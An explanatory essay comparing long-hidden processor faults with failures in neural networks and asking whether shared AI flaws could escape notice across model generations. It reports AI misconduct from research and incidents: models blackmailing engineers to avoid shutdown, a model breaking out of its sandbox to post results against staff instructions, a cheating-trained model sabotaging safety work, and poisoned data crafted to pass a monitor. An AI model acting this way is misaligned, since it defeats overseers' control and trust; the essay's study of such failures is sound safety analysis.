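Computer makers responded by refreshing memory more often, which was the only practical remedy for modules already in use. More frequent refreshing takes extra time and energy, and it works less well as chips become more prone to bit flips. Opening a row 139,000 times takes 7.6 milliseconds, and Kim and colleagues saw no errors when they refreshed memory at least every 8 milliseconds. By 2023, about 10,000 openings could flip a bit in the newest chips. At the same speed, that takes 0.55 milliseconds, so preventing flips by refreshing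 alone would mean refreshing more than 100 times as often as the standard requires.

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence with less overhead. Each time a row closes, the memory controller has a 0.001 probability of refreshing one of the two neighbouring rows, so each neighbour has a 0.0005 chance of being refreshed. The chance that a given neighbour goes without a refresh over 139,000 closings is below one in 10³⁰. Over 10,000 closings it is about 0.7%, which is far too high, so newer chips need a higher refresh probability and lose more speed.

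Manufacturers built a different defence into DDR4, their next generation of memory, and called the new chips free of Rowhammer. Mutlu's group disproved this in 2020 with an attack that hammers many rows at once. Mutlu wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet found a solution that was both efficient and completely secure.

### Sinkclose and EntrySign

System Management Mode (SMM), a processor mode that has existed since the 386, runs firmware for jobs such as shutting down an overheating processor. It has more privileges than the kernel, and a lock is supposed to stop the kernel from changing SMM's settings. AMD's *SMM Lock Bypass*, published on 9 August 2024, confirms that an attacker who controls the kernel could change them with the lock on, because the processor did not properly check one of its control registers.

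The researchers who found the flaw called it Sinkclose. According to PC Perspective's *AMD Exclusive … Bootkit. Meet Sinkclose* (2024), it exploits TClose, a feature AMD kept for old devices that use the same memory addresses as SMM. Engadget's *Researchers discover potentially catastrophic exploit present in AMD chips for decades* reports that the flaw dates to at least 2006.

Sinkclose would mainly help attackers hide, since they must already control the kernel to use it and can therefore do almost anything on the computer. Nissim and Okupski (2024) point out in *AMD Sinkclose* that code in SMM is invisible to the operating system, the hypervisor and antivirus software. Malware placed there could also be extremely hard to remove. AMD's firmware fixes are dated April to October 2024, and the oldest server chips on its list came out in 2017, about a decade after the flaw first appeared.

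Intel's *Sinkclose* (2024) states that Intel's processors are unaffected and that it had recognised System Management Mode (SMM) as a likely target more than ten years earlier. A manufacturer could therefore have known to check SMM for faults, even though this one caused no symptoms.

EntrySign concerns the microcode updates that AMD signs so that its processors can reject forgeries. The signature covers a hash, a short value computed from the update, so creating a different update with the same hash should be practically impossible. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, an algorithm designed to show that a message comes from someone who holds a secret key.

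CMAC processes data in blocks, combining each block with the previous result and encrypting the combination. According to Google's explanation, quoted by Openwall (2025), CMAC is unsafe as a hash if the attacker has the key. The attacker can change part of an update, calculate which intermediate result would lead back to the original hash, and insert a block that produces it. Every processor had to contain the key to check updates. TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key from a public standards document since the first Zen chips.

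The attacker needs administrator rights to load the forged update. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete fix requires new firmware from the computer's manufacturer because the faulty check is in the hardware and runs early. 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* reports that Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024 and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later.

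### Processors that calculate wrongly

A design fault is present in every chip of that design. *SiliFuzz* (2021) distinguishes such faults from electrical defects, which affect only one or a few chips and often only one core. An electrical defect may be present from the start or develop as the circuits age. If it produces a wrong result with no error signal, engineers call this silent data corruption.

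In 2021, Google and Meta both reported that faulty processor cores were a regular problem in their data centres. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls these cores "mercurial" because a small change to a program can greatly change how often they fail. Google found a few of them per several thousand machines, and Meta found hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. One of Meta's machines occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

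Neither company published exact rates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published them for Alibaba in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. Alibaba tested more than a million processors over 32 months, and 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty, or about one in 2,800. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the processor design, and did not fall in newer designs.

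Alibaba tested its processors before putting them into service and caught 90% of the faulty ones. The rest, about 35 in every million processors, passed those tests, and some also passed several later rounds. The true rate is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues also found faults that their 633 test programs could not detect.

Wrong results can be hard to recognise. In calculations with fractional numbers, the defects mostly changed the less important digits, so the answers looked plausible. Some processors failed only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. In one case described by Wang and colleagues, a storage program kept reporting damaged data, and engineers took weeks to trace the reports to one processor that was miscalculating checksums.

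Operators look for faulty processors by running calculations with known answers or by comparing the results of many machines. According to Meta (2022), a processor typically gets a few hours of tests at its manufacturer and at best a couple of days at the company that assembles the server. Meta then runs its own tests, some on machines that are out of service and others on machines while they work.

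Semiconductor Engineering (2026) describes ITHICA, a method from Stanford and Google that turns ordinary programs into tests for hardware defects by adding checks on their instructions. On more than 3,000 servers, these checks detected 39% more defective machines than the test programs' own checks did.

### Corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare defects are likely to affect it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites reports from two companies. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics processors and attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures exclude any undetected corruption.

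In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the damage using 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They had removed other sources of variation, so any difference between the two training runs came from the defect.

At each step, training calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust the model's weights (its learned numbers). The worst error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size on one machine and below 2% on 12 of the 15. Over a longer run, the models trained on the faulty machines predicted about as well as those trained on the healthy ones, but their weights drifted to different values. When the researchers trained existing models further for particular tasks, the prediction error jumped on some machines, and in some cases the corruption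 ruined the model.

A real training run has no fault-free copy to compare with, since duplicating the work would roughly double the computing required. The size of the first error is also a poor guide to how much harm it will do. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later steps and leave lasting damage. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, reports that ByteDance engineers often could not tell faulty hardware from a software problem, and that the industry's usual tests missed defective chips.

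### Raptor Lake

Intel launched its 13th-generation desktop processors, code-named Raptor Lake, in 2022, and based the 14th generation on the same design. Some of these processors became unstable and crashed. According to Notebookcheck, Korean players of the game Tekken 8 were the first to report the problem widely.

Motherboards and Intel's own microcode both contributed to the problem. People first suspected the games and the motherboards, many of which let the processor draw more power than Intel recommended. On 22 July 2024, Intel announced that a microcode algorithm had been requesting the wrong voltages, in a statement that Rossmann Group reproduces.

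In September, Intel traced the instability to the clock tree, the circuit that distributes the clock signal within a core. High voltage and heat age this circuit, changing how much of each cycle the signal is on. Some parts of the core may then have too little time to finish their work. A worn processor can still run at a higher voltage, which makes its circuits switch faster, but it becomes unstable when the voltage it receives is below its new, higher minimum.

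Slashdot's *Intel Releases Critical Microcode Fix for 13th and 14th Gen CPU Voltage* lists the four conditions that Intel blamed:

- motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power limits
- an algorithm that let processors keep running at high speed when they were too hot
- frequent requests for high voltage
- microcode that raised the voltage while the processor had little to do.

Intel released several microcode updates. The August 2024 update, 0x129, limited requests above 1.55 volts, and Intel described it as a partial measure. The September update, 0x12B, also addressed the high voltages under light loads. Puget Systems, a computer builder, wrote that this should be the last update needed, but Intel released another, 0x12F, in 2025. Intel said it had received a limited number of reports about computers that ran for days under light loads, and that its explanation of the cause had not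 changed.

Microcode controls how much voltage a processor requests, but updating it could not repair circuits that had already worn out. Intel therefore presented the 0x129 update as prevention for processors that were still stable, and owners of unstable ones needed replacements. Intel also extended the warranty, which mattered even to owners without symptoms because their processors might have aged considerably before they installed the updates.

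### Latent periods compared

| Fault | First affected product | Public explanation | Latent period | Repair | Visible symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | 2010 | 2014 | About 4 years | More frequent refreshing from 2015; no complete fix by 2023 | Rare in normal use |
| Sinkclose | 2006 or earlier | August 2024 | About 18 years or more | Firmware dated April to October 2024 | None |
| EntrySign | 2017 | Early 2025 | Nearly 8 years | About 2.5 months after Google's report | None |
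| Defective individual processors | Differs for each chip | 2021 (Google and Meta) | Differs for each chip | Replacement, sometimes after weeks or months of searching | Wrong results, often mistaken for software errors |
| Raptor Lake instability | 2022 | July 2024 | Under 2 years | Main updates within about 2 months, another in 2025; replacement of worn chips | Crashes |

The time Spectre went undiscovered, seven or 22 years depending on how one counts, is therefore not exceptional. Sinkclose, which does not involve speculative execution, remained unknown for about as long as the higher figure. Spectre is more unusual in how many manufacturers it affected, although Rowhammer also appeared in the products of all three major memory makers.

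The Raptor Lake fault, which caused crashes, had the shortest latent period, and the two AMD flaws without symptoms had the longest. This fits the older cases, but there are too few faults here to calculate a typical delay.

The table also includes only faults that someone found and made public. A flaw that has been in processors since 2006 and is still unknown would have a longer latent period than any listed, but it cannot appear here. For recent products, the table is biased towards short delays, because a fault in a 2022 chip can appear only if someone found it within about four years.

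## Neural network failures that were present before anyone found them

Neural networks also inherit their design from earlier generations, and several of their failures spread through many models before anyone described them. A neural network is a long calculation that uses learned weights. A failure can come from the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the training method and data, or a mistake in the code. Only a mistake in the code resembles an ordinary processor erratum, because the software departs from its intended design. When the failure comes from the architecture or training, everything works as designed, as it did with Spectre.

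### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described images that a network gets wrong although people see nothing unusual in them. For an image *x* that the network recognised, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network assign that label to *x* + *r*.

For every image tested, the search found a small change that made the network misclassify it. This held for small networks that classify handwritten digits, for AlexNet (a 2012 network that classifies objects in photographs) and for a network with about a billion weights. AlexNet classified a series of altered pictures as ostriches after an average change of about 0.65% of the pixel range. One digit network misclassified every image after changes averaging 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 5% of images after random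 noise five times as strong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples mainly to networks behaving almost linearly. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it reads 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.06 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 784 × 0.06 × 0.1, or about 4.7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by only about 0.17, so tests with random noise are unlikely to reveal the fault.

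This explanation also fits two of Szegedy and colleagues' other results. Linear classifiers were vulnerable too, and images made to fool one network often fooled another. Of the images made to fool one digit-recognition network, 20.3% also fooled a smaller one. People had evaded simple classifiers before, for instance by rewording spam to get past a filter, but few expected such tiny changes to defeat the best image networks.

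Both papers proposed adding adversarial examples to the training data. This makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, because a network mainly learns to resist the kinds of change it was trained on. The fault is dangerous mainly where someone gains by causing the network to make errors.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An assistant built on such a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and often outside material, such as a web page or an e-mail, all as one sequence of tokens. This allows an attack called prompt injection, in which someone writes instructions into the web page and the model may follow them.

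Processors mark kernel pages with a permission bit, but an ordinary language model has no equivalent that separates instructions from data. Developers can label outside text and train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they rely on learned behavior and don't enforce the separation.

Prompt injection is an architectural fault, and the harm it can do depends on the product. It could do little when a model only wrote text for the person typing the prompt, but it became dangerous when developers let models read strangers' text and also send e-mails or run programs.

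### Glitch tokens

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection but missing from the second gets its own token, which never appears in the training data.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across tokens that triggered odd responses while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Strange strings kept appearing near the centre of the set of embeddings. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Others made a GPT-3 model evade the request or insult the user.

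Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) tested all 50,257 tokens and narrowed them down to 374 problematic ones. About 133 of these were truly strange, and the rest were mostly word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023, but other OpenAI models still behaved oddly. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* notes that all GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared the same tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the fault went unnoticed for about four years.

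Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search. In many models, training gradually shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens, so a very small embedding is a warning sign. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% when asked to repeat it. Every model they tested had such tokens, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Four of their results support the explanation that mismatched data is the cause:

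| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

A new tokenizer can also introduce new glitch tokens. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the known ones. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found other glitch tokens in it, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

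Most glitch tokens are harmless, though Land and Bartolo warn that they can disrupt programs that process outside text and might help attackers get around a model's safety training. Researchers were still working on repairs in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed converting the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn a fact in one direction only. The researchers invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them, with 30 facts in each group and 30 wordings of each fact. When the description came first in training, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could do so 0% of the time, and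 the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help.

The cause is mainly the training method. These models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but it need not make A more likely after B. The model easily draws the reverse conclusion when the statement is in its prompt, so it can still reason in both directions.

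In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have been trained not to reveal personal information. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance.

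Another group reported the same phenomenon within days, and a third found evidence for it with a different method at about the same time. The oldest model in Berglund and colleagues' tests was GPT-3, from 2020, so the latent period was three years. GPT-3's architecture, the transformer, dates from 2017, but the first transformers were translation systems, so nobody could have run this test on them in quite the same way.

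*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, greatly improved the results. The training objective may also matter. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama.

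By 2026, researchers had several remedies for the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies why the problem is milder in models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to solve it in ordinary next-token models by adding regularising examples to the training data, and calls earlier remedies unreasonable. That is too harsh on reverse training, which works but uses every text twice. An assistant can also avoid the problem by looking the fact up, which puts it in the prompt. The reversal curse makes models less reliable, but it is not dangerous in itself.

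### Attention sinks

In a transformer, components called attention heads determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. A head gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If ten tokens have equal scores, each gets 0.1. Because the shares always add up to 1, a head cannot give every token a share of zero.

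An attention head must distribute its attention even when no token holds useful information for it. In trained models, a large share usually goes to the first token of the text, regardless of that token's meaning. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) credits Xiao and colleagues with formally identifying these attention sinks in 2023. That same year, Darcet and colleagues found that image transformers use some redundant patches in a similar way. In 2024, Sun and colleagues linked sinks to outlier activations, which are internal values far larger than the rest. These findings came six to seven years after the transformer was introduced.

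The remedy is a gate that can turn off an attention head by multiplying its output by a number computed from the current input. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding one reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate value, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. The large activations are therefore not the only cause of attention sinks.

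*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates eliminated attention sinks if they responded to the model's current internal state, but not if their values were fixed. This suggests that models learn sinks during training to work around the architecture's lack of an off switch.

Attention sinks are mostly harmless, but they may limit how well models handle long texts. On a test with 128,000 tokens, longer than the texts used in training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. That evidence comes from a model with 15 billion weights, and newer models often differ in architecture and text length. Developers also have to add the fix before or during training, much as a hardware fix reaches only new chips.

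### Mistakes in the code

In 2024, developers found an averaging error in how widely used training code handled gradient accumulation. Training normally adjusts the weights after processing a batch of examples. If the batch doesn't fit into memory, gradient accumulation splits it into parts and adds up their gradients, which should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

The faulty code averages the error within each part and then averages those averages. Suppose one part has 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty code gives 1.5, because it gives each token in the short part nine times the weight of a token in the long part. Training still works, but slightly worse, and the difference is easy to mistake for normal variation.

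Like the Pentium's division bug, this fault can be checked against a correct answer. It affected every run that used the code with parts of unequal length, whereas defective processors corrupt only some training runs. Correcting the code fixes later runs but does not change the weights of finished models.

Land and Bartolo found smaller mistakes of this kind in tokenizers. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 emoji tokens that no text could produce. Google's Gemma wrongly split its tokens for HTML tags, and its developers released a fix after the report.

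### Emergent misalignment

The failures described since 2025 mostly concern fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, gives expressions of sympathy for Nazism as an example in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. According to the abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It was even stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in reasoning models.

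Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results instead of showing it examples. They linked it to internal patterns that resemble a malicious character. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

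*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a reason why the behaviour spreads. A model can learn to misbehave on only one subject, but general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more stable against small changes, so ordinary training tends towards it.

Emergent misalignment can occur without malicious training data. *Position* (2026) describes it in a small Llama model trained on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on unusual data of any kind, which complicates the explanation based on a malicious character.

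Emergent misalignment can be dangerous in models that act on their own. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used it for safety work in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it does not associate cheating with being malicious. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* (2026) reports that this almost eliminated the blatant misalignment and that Anthropic already uses it in training Claude.

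### Harmful data that looks harmless

When developers screen training data for harmful content, they can miss effects that don't depend on anything visible in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists picks up the trait if both models started from the same weights. The strength of the effect varies between models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to love cats because it was the only open model that reliably showed the intended preference.

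In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested screening by telling a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Few real attackers would have such access, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the experiment shows that data can pass a content check without being safe.

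A month later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that even training a model on suspicious data to test its effect can miss that effect. A teacher model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on 20 times as much poisoned data without the ordinary lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

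Every poisoned example has both the number task and the name Michael, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where *L* is the share of the trait that passes to the student:

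*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula gives the right general pattern, but it doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes work without clean data.

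The same effect weakened inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that asked the model to cheat. Tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead clean answers with a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the cheating prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. A developer who tested only the model trained entirely on cheating examples would have missed most of the problem.

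These experiments used small models and data the researchers built for the purpose. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

### Disputed latent periods

| Failure | Main source | First affected design | Described | Latent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Architecture and training | AlexNet, 2012, or digit networks, 1998 or earlier | 2013 | About 1 year, or at least 15 |
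| Glitch tokens | Training data | GPT-2, 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years |
| Reversal curse | Training method | GPT-3, 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years |
| Attention sinks | Architecture | Transformer, 2017 | 2023 | About 6 years |
| Gradient accumulation error | Code | Differs for each program | 2024 | Differs for each program |
| Emergent misalignment | Training method | GPT-4o, 2024, or earlier | 2025 | Under 1 year, or longer |
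| Subliminal learning | Training method | Not established | 2025 | Not established |
| Effect of diluted poison | Training method | Qwen3, 2025, or digit networks, 1998 or earlier | 2026 | 1 to 2 years, or at least 28 |

As with Meltdown, the latent period depends on whether one counts only the tested products or every earlier product of the same design. The last row is the most extreme case. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits, a type that has existed since the 1990s. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as a 7. When they added 9,000 clean images, the figure rose to 60.5%. Someone could have run this experiment decades ago, but had little reason to because few people then trained networks on data from strangers.

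The longer figure for emergent misalignment is also doubtful because older models may not have had the failure. It was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and a model has to be fairly capable before it can generalise from insecure code to malicious advice. A short latent period may therefore mean that researchers found the failure quickly, or only that the models capable of it were new.

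## Could a fault shared by AI models stay hidden for many generations?

Researchers found most of the neural network failures described above within about six years, but only because somebody looked for them or came across them. The processor record suggests that a fault could pass from one AI model to the next for much longer. The argument has three premises:

1. Successive models share much of their design, so a fault in that design can pass from one to the next.
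2. Developers test mainly for kinds of failure they already know.
3. A fault with no visible symptoms passes those tests.

If all three are true, a long series of releases without trouble is only weak evidence that no such fault exists.

How weak a clean test record is as evidence depends on how much the tests change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family of models has a 50% chance of containing a certain fault, and that one round of tests has a 20% chance of revealing the fault if it is there. If ten releases each pass a new, independent round, the chance of a fault falls to about 10%. If developers repeat the same round ten times, it falls only to 44%, because the repeats add no information. Processor makers repeated tests that ignored timing, so two decades of good results were no evidence that their chips were free of Spectre.

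### Learning from each release

The closest published version of this argument is John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and correct it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this method works for alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on situations where the method fails, such as when nobody can see the problem.

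*Returning to ARC* argues that different safety methods may well fail at around the same point, and that nobody knows when. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to break down once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them. If so, combining several methods would add less protection than it seems to. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

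OpenAI takes the opposite view, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Its post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes progress as a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. The company also uses several layers of defence, so a failure must get past all of them. But it concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a policy would miss a fault without symptoms, which would never produce that evidence.

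Some people argue that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, because nobody would have a chance to correct a powerful enough AI that went wrong. Critics can accept this and still think developers can learn something from weaker systems beforehand. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and work carefully towards one that always does. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless.

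Both sides agree that people can usually fix problems they can see. They disagree about whether the serious faults will be visible in weaker systems, while people can still recover from mistakes.

### What the models share

In fictional tests, AI models from several companies have sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That training had worked well enough for chatbots, but in tests where the model could use tools, the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it about AIs, probably including science fiction. It misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

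Other companies train on similar text, which may explain why their models behaved alike. But a model does not always keep what it learns from its early training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the harmful effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about well-behaved AIs survived later training. The two teams used different models and documents, so these results don't establish how often a fault learned from the data survives later training.

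Developers also change more between models than processor makers usually changed between chips. A new tokenizer or training method can remove an old fault by accident. The argument is therefore strongest for faults in the parts that nearly everyone keeps, such as the transformer and training on large amounts of human text.

### Tests that missed something

No complete specification exists for how an AI model should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that people cannot write all human values down as rules. Testers can therefore check for particular failures but can't compare the model with a full description of correct behaviour. They are in much the same position as the engineers whose instruction set did not specify timing.

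OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's tests had missed. They involved a model that could work on a task for very long periods and that only OpenAI staff could use. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub.

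Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. Some might also have broken out if they had been more persistent, but the tests could not show this. A tendency can therefore stay hidden because models aren't yet capable enough to act on it, which has no close equivalent in the Spectre case.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company presents this as a success for iterative deployment, with good reason, because a small, monitored release revealed problems before a larger one could spread them. But these failures had obvious symptoms, and a fault that left no public post and triggered no alarm would have been much harder to notice.

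The case also shows a drawback of keeping models inside a laboratory, where outsiders cannot test them. Most of the people who found Spectre and Meltdown did not work for chipmakers, but they could test the chips because anyone could buy them.

### AI systems that find old flaws

The best argument against a fault staying hidden for long is that searching for faults now takes much less effort. In 2026, AI systems found several software flaws that people had missed for decades.

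One was in EDK II, an open-source project that underpins most server firmware, the code that starts a computer before its operating system. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) explains that the flaw affects computers starting up over a network. A wrong length calculation lets an oversized error message overflow the memory reserved for it. An attacker on the network can use this to stop the computer from starting, or to run code on it if they know its firmware version.

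The calculation dates from April 2008. Google's review system, based on its Gemini model, flagged it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the two discoveries were independent. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) notes that maintainers had revised the code four times without catching the flaw, and that security auditors and automated testing had also missed it.

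Other searches were just as productive:

- **EPICS**, software that controls particle accelerators and other equipment, had four flaws between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. An AI system found them in 3 hours and 49 minutes, according to a security specialist quoted by The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*.
- **PHP**, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites, had two critical flaws that let attackers take over a server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. Exploiting them took an unusually complex series of steps, which may be why they lasted for decades.
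- **A WordPress plugin** used by more than 40,000 sites had a critical flaw that a journalist with no coding experience found in six hours with two free AI models. The journalist describes the search in Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*.

Two companies found the EDK II flaw within about four months of each other, after it had apparently gone unnoticed for 18 years. Similarly, several people discovered Spectre and Meltdown at nearly the same time in 2017. A new search method can uncover many long-hidden flaws at once.

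Repairs still take time. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach computers in use. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle because AI was finding so many bugs.

These were flaws in program code, and most, such as a message overflowing its memory, were easy to recognise as errors once someone pointed them out. A harmful tendency in a neural network, however, is spread over billions of learned numbers, and a searcher first has to decide what counts as harmful.

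Automated search already works well where people have made that decision. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system that looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed everything found by the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, and reports that it did so for safeguards against biological weapons.

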